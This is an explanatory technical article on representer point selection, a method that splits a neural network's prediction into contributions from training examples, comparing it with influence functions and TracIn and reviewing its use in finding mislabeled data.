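# Representer point selection: tracing a neural network's predictions to its training examples

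## How a prediction is split among training examples

Representer point selection traces a neural network's prediction back to individual training examples. Yeh, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. When a network classifies a photograph as a horse, the method assigns a number to every photograph in the training set. Some numbers are positive and some negative, and they add up to the network's score for "horse". The photographs whose numbers are furthest from zero are the representer points, which someone can look at to understand the prediction.

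Representer point selection is one of many methods for training data attribution, which means estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's prediction. The simplest way is leave-one-out retraining, in which one deletes an example, trains the model again and sees what changes. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes this as requiring too much computation to be practical even for small models. Influence functions, an older statistical tool, approximate the result without retraining. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) places representer points in a separate family of methods, which break the model's actual prediction into a sum of contributions.

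### Features, logits and stationary points

In an image classifier, the layers before the final one turn the image into a list of numbers f, called the last-layer features. The final layer is linear. It multiplies f by a weight matrix W to produce one score per class, and these scores are called the logits, z = Wf. Each class has its own row in W, so the logit for "horse" is the dot product of the horse row with f. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

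Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions on the training examples move away from their labels. Developers often add L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, multiplied by a strength λ. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the total. A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of this total is exactly zero. It may be a global minimum, a local minimum, or a saddle point.

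Kernel methods predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the kernel. *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) proved that if training such a method minimizes a loss on the training predictions plus a penalty that grows with the size of the learned function, the solution is always a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. The theorem does not cover deep networks, because a network learns its own features, and the function it learns need not lie in the space of functions that a fixed kernel defines. The theorem also applies only to true minimizers, which gradient descent on a deep network is rarely guaranteed to find.

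### The 2018 theorem

Yeh and colleagues got round both obstacles by taking the features as they come and applying the argument to the last layer alone. Suppose there are n training examples. Write fᵢ for the features of example i, zᵢ = Wfᵢ for its logits and Lᵢ for its loss. The training objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ‖W‖²

with λ greater than zero. The penalty covers only the last-layer weights. At a stationary point the gradient with respect to W vanishes:

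(1/n) Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂W + 2λW = 0

W affects the loss on example i only through the logits Wfᵢ, so the chain rule gives ∂Lᵢ/∂W = (∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ) fᵢᵀ. Substituting this and solving for W yields

W = Σᵢ αᵢ fᵢᵀ, where αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) ∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ

The last-layer weights are therefore nothing but a sum of the training examples' features, each with a multiplier αᵢ. It remains to multiply both sides by the features fₜ of a test input:

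zₜ = Wfₜ = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · fₜ)

The proof does not require the stationary point to be a minimum, and it holds for any number of layers below the last.

The multiplier αᵢ has one number per class and doesn't depend on the test input. *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023), a follow-up paper, calls it the global importance of the example. The dot product fᵢ · fₜ measures how similar the training example and the test input are in the network's features. The product of the two is the representer value. A training image that closely resembles the test image still contributes little if its α is near zero. An image with a large α also contributes little if its features are unrelated to those of the test image.

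The size of αᵢ can be pictured as the strength of training example i's pull on W. The penalty constantly pulls W towards zero, and training examples whose loss would rise if W shrank pull the other way. At a stationary point, these forces balance.

Some other papers give slightly different formulas from the one above. Tsai and colleagues use λ/2 in front of the penalty where the 2018 paper has λ, so the denominator of their α is λn instead of 2λn. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) omits the formula's minus sign, which would reverse the sign of every contribution.

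The dot product of features is a kernel, and *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced the competing attribution method TracIn, describes representer point selection as effectively a kernel method. Unlike in the classical setting, the network has learned the kernel from the same training examples that the sum divides the credit among. A photograph may have helped the lower layers learn to detect manes or hooves, but the sum has no term for that contribution. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, counts the restriction to the final linear layer as a weakness that can make the results significantly worse.

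### Excitatory and inhibitory points

Yeh and colleagues call a training example excitatory for a class if its representer value is positive, which raises the class's logit, and inhibitory if the value is negative, which lowers it. Each example has a separate α for every class, so the same photograph can be excitatory for "horse" and inhibitory for "deer" on the same test image.

Yeh and colleagues consider the inhibitory points the method's main attraction. Excitatory points help explain why a network favours a class, while inhibitory points are meant to show why it does not favour another, by identifying training images that look like the test image but have a different label.

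The sign depends on both factors, as a calculation small enough to do by hand makes clear. Take a model with one feature, one weight w and squared loss, ½(prediction − label)². There are three training examples, the second of which has a wrong label. Choose λ so that 2λn = 1. The derivative of the loss is then prediction minus label, and α is simply label minus prediction. Setting the gradient to zero gives

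(w − 1) + (w + 1) + (w − 1) + w = 0

where the first three terms come from the examples and the last from the penalty. So 4w = 1 and w = 0.25. For a test input with feature 2 the model predicts 0.5, which splits as follows.

| Training example | Feature | Label | Prediction | α | Representer value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 (wrong label) | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | −1.25 | −2.5 |
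| 3 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 1.5 |

The representer values add up to 0.5, as they must. Example 3 has a negative α but is still excitatory, because its feature has the opposite sign to the test feature. A negative label on the opposite side of zero from the test feature is evidence for a positive slope. Example 2 has the largest α in absolute value because the model fits it worst. This link between poor fit and large α is why α might help find wrong labels.

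The values are all larger in magnitude than the prediction they add up to. A score of 0.5 is the sum of contributions of 3 and −2.5, which nearly cancel.

### The split is exact but not unique

Tsai and colleagues use "efficiency" to mean that the contributions add up to the prediction. This property alone does not determine how the credit is split. In the example, any three multipliers reproduce the model as long as Σᵢ αᵢfᵢ = 0.25. Multipliers of 0.25, 0 and 0 meet this condition, and they give the first training example all the credit for every prediction.

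Tsai and colleagues prove more generally that adding to α any vector that the matrix of similarities between training examples sends to zero leaves the function unchanged at every input. Such vectors always exist when there are more training examples than features, as is normal for an image classifier. Many choices of α therefore give the same predictions, and Tsai and colleagues keep the one given by the derivative because it measures how sensitive the loss is to the prediction on each example.

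*Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026) writes each prediction as a weighted combination of the training labels, whereas the 2018 formula uses the training errors. The paper analyses simulated data for Ariel, a European space telescope for studying the atmospheres of distant planets, with a model whose output layer is linear. For the three examples above, its approach gives contributions of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The total is still 0.5, but all three contributions are the same size, so the example with the wrong label no longer stands out.

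Sometimes the data allow only one split. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) constructs a regression problem with two features in which every training example but one has zero for its second feature. Only the remaining example can contribute to the second weight, so any valid split must give it that weight's entire share of a prediction. Real training sets, with thousands of similar images, are much closer to the ambiguous case.

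### Training with the penalty, or refitting a finished model

The theorem holds only at a stationary point of a penalized objective, and ordinary training rarely brings a network to such a point. Yeh and colleagues give two procedures for reaching one.

If the developer controls the training, they can train the network on the true labels with the L2 penalty on its last layer from the start. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent brings the network close to a stationary point. To reach it, the developer then switches to either gradient descent with line search, which tests how far to move at each step, or L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients. This last stage can keep the features fixed and adjust only W, so it takes little computation.

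The optimization must be precise because any gradient G left when the optimizer stops makes the sum of representer values differ from the true logits by Gfₜ/(2λ). With λ = 0.001, dividing by 2λ multiplies the leftover gradient by 500. Shiina18, a programmer who published an independent implementation on GitHub, allows up to 40,000 optimization steps and stops early only if the average absolute gradient falls below one millionth. The theorem leaves out the bias, a constant that many last layers add to each logit. Shiina18's code penalizes the bias together with the weights, which is equivalent to giving every example one extra feature equal to 1, so the proof still holds.

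For a model that is already trained, perhaps without any penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with the L2 penalty added. They start from the original W and use the original model's outputs as targets in place of the labels. They advise against training the model again because the new run could end at a different stationary point, and its representer points would then explain a different model. With the features fixed, the refit is a convex problem, so it has no poor local minima. A smaller λ allows a closer match to the original model but can lengthen the optimization.

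The refit must use a loss that Yeh and colleagues call "suitable", meaning that whenever the loss reaches its minimum, the new outputs after the activation function equal the old ones. For softmax, they use cross-entropy between the old and new probabilities. They also derive a suitable loss for ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets them extend the method to hidden layers by treating the layer of interest as the output and using everything below it to compute the features.

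In Madsen and colleagues' terms, a method that needs a specially regularized last layer could count as intrinsic, meaning that the model must be designed for it. Refitting the last layer makes the method post hoc, meaning that it can be used on a model that is already trained. The research project deel-ai also uses this version in its software, where *Representer Point Selection* takes a trained model and fits a "surrogate" last layer with a penalty and line search.

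### Where the labels enter

The two procedures share one formula for α but fill it with different things. Let t be the target probabilities for an example and p the probabilities that the fitted model gives it. The cross-entropy loss is −Σⱼ tⱼ log pⱼ, with j running over the classes. Because the targets add up to one, writing p out in terms of the logits turns this into

L = −Σⱼ tⱼzⱼ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

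and its derivative with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ − tⱼ. Hence αⱼ = (tⱼ − pⱼ)/(2λn).

When the network is trained on the true labels, t is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and α is proportional to t minus the predicted probability. An example's α is therefore always positive for its own class and negative for every other class, and it is larger in magnitude the worse the model fits the example. If the network gives one horse photograph a probability of 0.99 for "horse" and another 0.20, their α values for that class are in the ratio 0.01 to 0.80, so the second photograph has eighty times the weight of the first before similarity is taken into account.

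Nolting and colleagues' work on gorillas fits this pattern. They trained linear classifiers to tell males from females using the features of a network built to recognize individual animals. They then split the classifiers into contributions from training images. Blackbacks, maturing males whose sex is hard to judge by eye, made up a disproportionate share of the images that contributed most.

In many image networks, a ReLU precedes the last layer, so all features are zero or positive and no dot product can be negative. A nonzero representer value therefore has the same sign as α. After training on the true labels, every training image with a nonzero value is excitatory for "horse" if it is labelled "horse" and inhibitory otherwise. The sign thus gives no information beyond the label, and any new information from the method is in the ranking.

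Under the refit, t is the original model's probability, and α is proportional to original minus refitted probability. The given label does not appear. It can matter only through the effect that it had on the original model during training. Refitting the three-example model shows how much this changes. The targets are now its own predictions, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. With the same penalty the new weight is 0.1875, and the multipliers are 0.0625, 0.0625 and −0.0625. Each example contributes 0.125 to the prediction at feature 2, and the one with the wrong label looks exactly like the first. (The total is 0.375 instead of 0.5 because the penalty shrinks the weight; as λ goes to zero the contributions approach one sixth each and the gap closes.)

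A large network often fits its training set almost perfectly, including the wrong labels. Its probabilities then nearly match the labels, so some of the lost information can be recovered from them. How much can be recovered depends on how thoroughly the original network memorized its data.

Yeh and colleagues checked the refit on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using an already trained image network, VGG-16. They set λ to 0.001, refitted the last layer, and summed the representer values for each training and test image. They passed these sums through softmax and compared the results with the model's output probabilities. The correlation was almost 1 on both training and test images, and the procedure took less than a minute. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than with the raw logits. The result shows that the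 optimizer can get close enough to a stationary point for the sum to work in practice, but it cannot show that the credit went to the right images, because any other set of multipliers that reproduces the same weights would have given the same correlation.

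## How representer values differ from influence functions

Influence functions approximate the result of leave-one-out retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning, and Yeh and colleagues used them as their main point of comparison a year later. Both methods produce a signed number for each training example, but a representer value is a share of the score that the model gives now, while an influence function estimates how the model would change if the example had more or less weight in training.

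### The effect of reweighting one example

Write θ for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z. Koh and Liang give one training example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the old minimum the gradient of the first part is zero, so the extra term leaves a gradient of ε∇L(z). The weights must move by an amount Δ that cancels it, which to a first approximation means HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. The weights therefore move at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z) as ε grows. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the influence function:

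influence of z on the test loss = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/n.

Koh and Liang checked the estimate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using logistic regression. They chose a test digit that the model got wrong and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They then deleted each image in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

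The derivation of influence functions assumes a strictly convex objective and a model at its minimum. Logistic regression can meet these assumptions, but deep networks generally violate both. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, notes that in neural networks they approximate the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes the effect of removing an example while keeping the predictions close to those of the trained model. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Bae and colleagues proposed this interpretation in 2022 and found influence functions accurate by that standard. They argued that earlier reports of failure had mostly made the mistake of comparing the estimates with retraining from scratch.

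### The link between the two in the last layer

Representer values treat the features as fixed, so a fair comparison does the same for influence functions. Take a model with a single logit z = w · f. (With several classes, one stacks the rows of W into a single vector.) Deleting training example i changes the logit of a test input by about

(1/n) fₜ · H⁻¹∇Lᵢ, where ∇Lᵢ = (∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ) fᵢ

The Hessian is the sum of a part D, which comes from the training examples, and 2λI, which comes from the penalty. If the penalty dominates, H is about 2λI, and the estimate becomes

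(1/(2λn)) (∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ) fᵢ · fₜ = −αᵢ fᵢ · fₜ

When D is zero, the estimated effect of deleting an example is minus its representer value, because deletion only removes that example's term from the sum. Otherwise, the remaining examples also constrain the weights, so the effect is smaller. Along a direction in which D has curvature h, the estimate is multiplied by 2λ/(2λ + h).

In the three-example model above, 2λ is 1/3 and h is 1, so the factor is one quarter. The last column shows the result of deleting the example and solving for w again, with the penalty and the weights of the other two examples unchanged.

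| Training example | Representer value | Influence estimate of deleting it | Actual change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| 2 (wrong label) | −2.5 | +0.625 | +0.833 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.375 | −0.5 |

Deleting the example with the wrong label raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1.333. Subtracting its representer value of −2.5 would give 3. The influence estimate of the change is too small because its Hessian still includes the deleted example. With squared loss, this is its only source of error.

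The size of a representer value also depends heavily on the penalty. If 2λn is 0.01 instead of 1, the model's prediction is 0.66, not very different from before. But the representer value of the wrong label is about −266, and the other two values almost cancel it. Deleting the wrong label would raise the prediction by only 1.33. Representer values can therefore rank examples within one model, but they do not measure how far the prediction would move if an example were deleted.

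With a single feature, the shrinking factor is the same for every example, so both methods give the same ranking. With two features they can disagree. Suppose there are 100 training examples, with squared loss and 2λn = 1 again. Ninety-nine of them have features (1, 0); 98 of these have the label 1 and one has the wrong label −1. The last example has features (0, 1) and label 1. For a test input with features (1, 1), the model predicts 1.47. The mislabeled example has a representer value of −1.97, much larger in magnitude than the last example's 0.5. But deleting the mislabeled example raises the prediction by only 0.02, while deleting the last example lowers it by 0.5. Influence functions rank these two examples correctly. Koh and Liang say the inverse Hessian measures the "resistance" of the other training points to a removal.

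Deletion can also be a poor measure of credit. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* points out that removing one of several copies is likely to have no effect, even if the copies matter a great deal together. In the example above, deleting one of the 98 correct copies lowers the prediction by 0.0003, but deleting all of them lowers it by 1.47. The copies' influence estimates add up to a drop of only 0.03, and their representer values add up to 2.94, so neither total is close to 1.47. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Koh and colleagues reported the same kind of underestimate for influence functions in 2019, although the summed estimates tended to rank groups of examples well.

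The inverse Hessian also affects which examples can count against a prediction. As noted above, when no feature is negative and the network has trained on the true labels, only images of another class can have negative representer values. Koh and Liang saw this pattern when they left H⁻¹ out of their formula for a logistic regression trained to tell 1s from 7s, using pixel values that are never negative. Every training 7 appeared to help with a test 7, and every 1 appeared to harm it. With H⁻¹ restored, many of the harmful images were 7s. Influence functions can therefore identify a misleading image of the right class, which representer points cannot do in this setting.

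### Explaining a score or a loss

Koh and Liang's formula measures influence on the loss for a test example, whereas representer values add up to a logit. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* considers this a limitation of representer points, since influence functions and TracIn can explain either a loss or a logit, and it is unclear how representer points could explain a loss.

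The difference matters most when the model is wrong. Suppose a network mistakes a horse for a deer. A training image that is excitatory for "deer" supports this wrong prediction and so raises the loss. The TracIn paper therefore treats excitatory points as the examples that reduce the loss when the model classifies the test input correctly, and inhibitory points as the ones that reduce it when the model misclassifies the input.

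The logit of the correct class does not fully solve the problem, because the loss depends on all the logits. Suppose the network gives a training photograph of a zebra probabilities of 0.4 for "zebra", 0.5 for "deer" and 0.1 for "horse". The photograph's α is then proportional to −0.1 for "horse" and −0.5 for "deer". If its features resemble those of a test horse, it is inhibitory for "horse", but it lowers the "deer" logit five times as much. If the network gives the test image equal probabilities for "horse" and "deer" and almost none for "zebra", the photograph lowers the loss overall.

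The same distinction helps explain a numerical problem that Yeh and colleagues found with influence functions. For more than 300 of 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images, the influence of every training image was exactly zero, so the training images could not be ranked. For roughly 200 more, even the largest value was between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸. Representer values did not have this problem. In an artificial dataset with two well-separated classes, all the influence values for a test point were also zero, while representer values picked out training points near the boundary between the classes.

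Yeh and colleagues attribute vanishing influence values to regions where the loss is flat. With cross-entropy, the gradient of the test loss contains a factor equal to the predicted probability minus the target, which is almost zero when the network is confident and correct. Computing the influence on the logit instead would remove this factor. Part of the advantage they reported for representer values therefore comes from explaining the logit rather than the loss, which influence functions can also do.

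Inverting H is a second source of instability. Koh and Liang add a small damping term to the diagonal of H so that the inverse exists, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* warns that the usual estimation procedure can diverge if this term is too small. In a last layer with an L2 penalty, the 2λI in the Hessian already acts as damping.

### Generalized representers

Tsai and colleagues showed in 2023 that representer points and influence functions have the same mathematical form. They started from axioms that an attribution method might reasonably satisfy:

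- Continuity: a tiny change to the test input makes only a tiny change to the attributions.
- Self-explanation: a training example that has no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other.
- Symmetric zero: if two training examples each affect their own predictions and the first has no effect on the second, then the second has none on the first.
- Symmetric cycle: going round any loop of training examples and multiplying the attributions from each to the next gives the same product in both directions.
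- Irreducibility: for any set of training examples, the matrix of their attributions to one another has a determinant of at least zero.

The last of these has little intuitive appeal. Tsai and colleagues include it, along with continuity, mainly because the mathematics of kernels requires it.

They proved that a method satisfies all five axioms if and only if the attribution from training example xᵢ to test input x is αᵢK(xᵢ, x), where K is a continuous positive-definite kernel. They call such methods generalized representers. This form follows mostly from the cycle axiom. Let φᵢⱼ be the attribution from example i to example j, and assume that none of these is zero. For a fixed example r, define αᵢ = φᵢᵣ/φᵣᵢ. Applying the axiom to the loop i, j, r gives φᵢⱼ/φⱼᵢ = αᵢ/αⱼ. Therefore φᵢⱼ/αᵢ stays the same when i and j are swapped, and this quantity is the kernel.

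The methods differ in what they use for α and K.

| Method | Global importance α | Kernel K |
|---|---|---|
| Representer points | Minus the derivative of the loss at the refitted model's output, divided by λn | Dot product of last-layer features |
| Influence functions | Minus the derivative of the training loss at the original model's output | Product of the two outputs' gradients with H⁻¹ between them |
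| TracIn | The same derivative at each saved checkpoint, times the learning rate | Dot product of the two outputs' gradients at that checkpoint |

(λn follows Tsai and colleagues' convention for the penalty.) TracIn adds up results from several checkpoints, each with its own kernel, so Tsai and colleagues treat it as an extension of the family. They also propose new combinations of the parts, such as pairing an α accumulated over training with the influence-function kernel.

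The five axioms do not determine whether a method should divide up a score or predict the effect of a deletion. For linear regression with squared loss and an L2 penalty, even the exact effect of deleting an example has the form αᵢK, apart from its sign. But it does not satisfy the separate efficiency axiom, which requires the contributions to add up to the prediction. In the three-example model, reversing the signs of the actual changes gives 0.5, −0.833 and 0.5, which add up to 0.167 rather than the predicted 0.5.

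Even with efficiency and a fixed kernel, α is not unique when the training examples' features are linearly dependent, as they always are when there are more examples than features. With 50,000 training images and 512 features each, α can change in at least 49,488 independent directions without changing any prediction. In the example with 99 identical inputs, any multipliers for them that add up to 0.97 give the same predictions, including a set that makes the example with the wrong label excitatory. That example's value of −1.97 comes only from the derivative formula. The influence estimate does not have this ambiguity, because the model and its objective determine H and the gradients.

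The L2 penalty is not essential either. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, derived similar sums for penalties that set many weights to zero or keep a weight matrix low-rank, and applied them to recommender systems. With these penalties, the similarity between two examples depends only on the directions that the model uses.

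### Computing time

Influence functions were much slower than representer points in 2018. For a model with p weights and n training examples, forming and inverting the Hessian directly takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid this by approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient, but they must repeat the approximation for each test example. Once the last layer is refit, computing the representer values for a test example takes only one dot product per training example.

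Yeh and colleagues timed both methods on 50 random test images from each of two datasets. On CIFAR-10, influence functions took an average of 267 seconds per test image, while representer values took 0.10 seconds after a one-time refit of 7 seconds. On Animals with Attributes, a set of animal photographs, influence functions averaged 173 seconds, while representer values averaged 0.19 seconds after a 12-second refit. For all 50 CIFAR-10 images, the total comes to about 3.7 hours for influence functions and 12 seconds for representer values, including the refit.

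Some of that gap came from the implementation. The TracIn paper's CIFAR-10 experiments restricted influence functions to the last layer and computed the inverse Hessian directly. The inverse does not depend on the test image, so it can be reused. Faster approximations for larger models followed. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Schioppa and colleagues sped up influence functions by three to four orders of magnitude in 2022.

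A popular approximation called EK-FAC still requires a lot of up-front computation. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) presents a method that avoids the Hessian and was two orders of magnitude faster than EK-FAC on the largest language models tested. That test used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, so EK-FAC's initial computation was spread over little later work.

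Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, save time by storing compressed gradients for all the training examples and reusing them for every query. They did not time representer points, but they did time representation similarity, which compares the model's internal representations of two examples and should take about as long per query. On GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, 487 queries took 20 hours with EK-FAC, 2.9 to 287 seconds with LoRIF, and 0.15 seconds with representation similarity. On a model with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 queries took 36 to 470 seconds with LoRIF and 7.3 seconds with representation similarity. LoRIF therefore took about 5 to 65 times as long per query on the larger model, compared with a gap of more than 900 times on both of the 2018 datasets.

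The slower settings of LoRIF were also the more accurate ones. On GPT2-small, Li and colleagues measured how well each method's scores predicted the outputs of models retrained on parts of the data. The correlation was 0.14 for the fastest setting and 0.34 for the slowest, against 0.39 for EK-FAC and 0.01 for representation similarity. (Representation similarity has no α, so its low score need not apply to representer points.)

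Model size is no longer much of an obstacle for influence methods. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran several of them on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors. But these methods still have to compute a gradient for every training example at least once, a step that LoRIF's query times leave out. For representer points, most of the computation is running the training examples forward through the network. Gradients also took more storage on GPT2-small, where LoRIF kept between 4 and 511 gibibytes of them in compressed form, compared with a third of a gibibyte for the stored representations.

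## Experiments with planted label errors

Researchers often test attribution methods by using them to look for wrong labels. They can plant the errors themselves and count how many a method finds. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of their training examples, trained a model, and gave every example a score. A simulated inspector then checked the examples from the highest score down, correcting any flipped labels. Koh and Liang measured the share of errors found after checking a given fraction of the data, and the test accuracy after retraining on the partly corrected set.

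Finding label errors with attribution involves no test image, so each training example needs its own score. Koh and Liang used self-influence, which estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the model were trained without it. The rise is often large for a mislabeled example, because few other examples support its label. In their test, checking examples in order of self-influence found errors faster than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random.

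### The 2018 experiment

Yeh and colleagues repeated the test using logistic regression on CIFAR-10 photographs of automobiles and horses. They flipped 40% of the labels, which left the model with a test accuracy of 0.55, little better than guessing. They then trained it on the given labels with an L2 penalty of 0.01 and ranked each photograph by the absolute value of its α for its labeled class. On average over five random splits of the data, this ranking found as many errors as influence functions did, and the retrained models were more accurate. Both methods did better than checking labels at random.

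The submitted version of the paper had a different experiment. According to the paper's NeurIPS reviews, that experiment used MNIST 1s and 7s, started from 85% accuracy, and included training loss as a baseline. The published text mentions four ranking scores but lists only three: α, influence and random.

One reviewer noticed that in the submitted results, after the inspector had checked 15% of the data, random checking had found fewer errors than loss or influence functions but led to higher test accuracy. One possible explanation is that accuracy depends on how the remaining errors are split between the classes as well as on their number. Suppose 40% of the horses and 40% of the automobiles are mislabeled. Correcting half of the errors at random leaves 20% of each class mislabeled, and a well-fitted model still puts its boundary where an image is equally likely to be a horse or an automobile.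 Correcting only the mislabeled horses fixes just as many errors but leaves 40% of the automobiles labeled "horse". The model would then call an image an automobile only if the true probability that it was one were above 83%. Such an imbalance could also explain why α and influence functions found equally many errors in the published experiment but led to different accuracies.

Another reviewer asked whether high importance implies a wrong label, since the training images with large positive representer values in the paper's illustrations were mostly correctly labelled images that resembled the test image. Unlike the label ranking, those values depend on a test image, but the question applies to α too. A large α means that the model fits an example badly, which can also happen when an unusual photograph is correctly labelled.

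The share of flagged examples that are real errors depends on how common errors are. If a cutoff flags 90% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones, 92% of the flagged examples are real errors when 40% of labels are wrong, as in the 2018 experiment. That share falls to 67% when 10% of labels are wrong and to 15% when 1% are. Planting many errors therefore makes any ranking used to find wrong labels look more precise than it would be on a fairly clean dataset.

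A third reviewer nevertheless found the debugging experiment more convincing than the paper's explanations of individual predictions and encouraged the authors to present the method as a debugging tool.

### Ranking by α is ranking by loss

The formula for α implies that the 2018 ranking is the same as a ranking by training loss. Let p be the probability the model gives to an example's labeled class. After training on the given labels with softmax and cross-entropy, the example's α for that class is (1 − p)/(2λn), and its loss is −log p. Both fall as p rises, and 2λn is the same for every example, so both scores rank the examples in the same order.

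| Probability of the labelled class | α × 2λn | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.30 |

Anyone who has this model's training losses therefore already has the ranking. The dot product of features, which is the part of the method specific to a test image, does not affect it. Success at finding label errors is evidence that the model has trouble fitting wrong labels, but not that representer values correctly divide the credit for a prediction.

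The equivalence does not hold if the last layer has been refitted to the network's own outputs, because α is then computed without the given label. If the original and refitted models both give a mislabeled horse a probability of 0.1 for its labeled class, its α for that class is zero, even though its loss on that label is high.

The submitted paper reported that representer values did better than loss. The equivalence would rule this out if the score were α alone, but one of the reviews describes the score as the representer value of each training example with itself. That value is α times the squared length of the example's feature vector, so it can rank the examples in a different order. The loss baseline may also have come from a model trained in another way.

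Self-influence also contains more than the loss. For a model with one logit, the estimated rise in an example's own loss after its deletion is

(1/n) (∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ)² fᵢ · H⁻¹fᵢ

The squared derivative measures how badly the model fits the example. The remaining factor is large when few other training examples have similar features, which can make wrong labels easier or harder to find. In the earlier model with 99 identical inputs and one different input, the mislabeled example has a self-influence of 0.039, while the correctly labeled example with the unique input has 0.125. Ranking by self-influence therefore puts the correct label ahead of the wrong one, while ranking by loss or by α puts the wrong label first.

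In *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data* (2020), Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues compared loss directly with both attribution methods on three time-series datasets. The table gives the share of errors found when 10% of the labels were wrong and the inspector checked 10% of the data. For each attribution method, it shows the result from the best ranking they tried.

| Dataset | Loss | Influence functions | Representer values | Random |
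|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic anomalies | 94% | 84% | 12% | 9% |
| Character trajectories | 88% | 81% | 38% | 9% |
| FordB | 71% | 46% | 9% | 11% |

Another advantage of loss was that it required almost no extra computation, but it failed when the model had not learned the task. With half of the labels in the anomaly data flipped, the model's accuracy was only 17%, which on a two-class problem means it had largely learned the classes the wrong way round. The half of the data with the highest loss then contained 17% of the errors.

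The poor results for representer values do not contradict the equivalence with loss, because Mercier and colleagues ranked examples by signed value, in descending or ascending order, rather than by the size of α for the labelled class. They also appear to have refitted the model to its own outputs, which would remove the given labels from the formula. Their comparison shows how much the choice of score matters, but it does not test the ranking that Yeh and colleagues used.

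### Errors that the network has memorized

Unlike logistic regression, a deep network can easily fit thousands of wrong labels. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* reported a test on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 with ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network. To make the mistakes realistic, the experimenters trained a network on the correct data, then changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class to which this network gave the highest probability. Training on the altered labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%.

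TracIn and influence functions ranked the examples by self-influence, and representer point selection ranked them by the size of α. All three methods used only the last layer. In the first 20% of its ranking, TracIn found more than 80% of the errors, while the other two methods each found less than 50%.

Memorization may explain part of this gap. The network's accuracy on the altered training set was 99.6%, so even if all its mistakes were on planted errors, it still fitted 96% of them. A memorized error has a small α. For example, if the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.999 and the correct label on a difficult photograph 0.99, the photograph's α is ten times as large.

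TracIn also uses checkpoints from earlier in training, when the network may not yet have memorized the label errors. In the last layer, an example's self-influence at one checkpoint is the learning rate times the squared length of p − t (the gap between predicted and target probabilities) times the squared length of the feature vector. TracIn's ranking therefore also largely measures how poorly the network fits each example, but at several points in training.

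The same paper's MNIST experiment suggests that memorization is not the whole explanation. The network reached only 89.94% accuracy on a training set with 10% wrong labels, about what one would expect if it had learned the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones. A ranking by loss should work well here, and so should α if the last layer was trained on the given labels. TracIn still found more errors than the other two methods. This may be because the refit used the network's own outputs as its targets. The paper describes the refit only as training to convergence with an L2 penalty added to the loss.

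Later work improved only slightly on the original method. In 2021, Sui, Wu and Sanner introduced RPS-LJE, a variant without the added L2 penalty, in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*. They flipped 20 to 30% of the labels in three datasets: the CIFAR-10 horses and automobiles, IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative, and German credit-risk records. They retrained the model each time the inspector had checked another 5% of the data.

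After the inspector had checked 40% of the CIFAR-10 images, RPS-LJE had found about 60 more errors than the original method, a difference of 3%. On the film reviews it found about 35 more, or 1%. Sui and colleagues left the original method out of the credit test because its refit does not work with the decision-tree model used there. They did not test TracIn because it needs saved checkpoints, so their results do not show whether RPS-LJE would have closed the gap seen in 2020. They ranked each example by its representer value with itself, and note that for the original method this selects the same suspects as ranking by the size of α.

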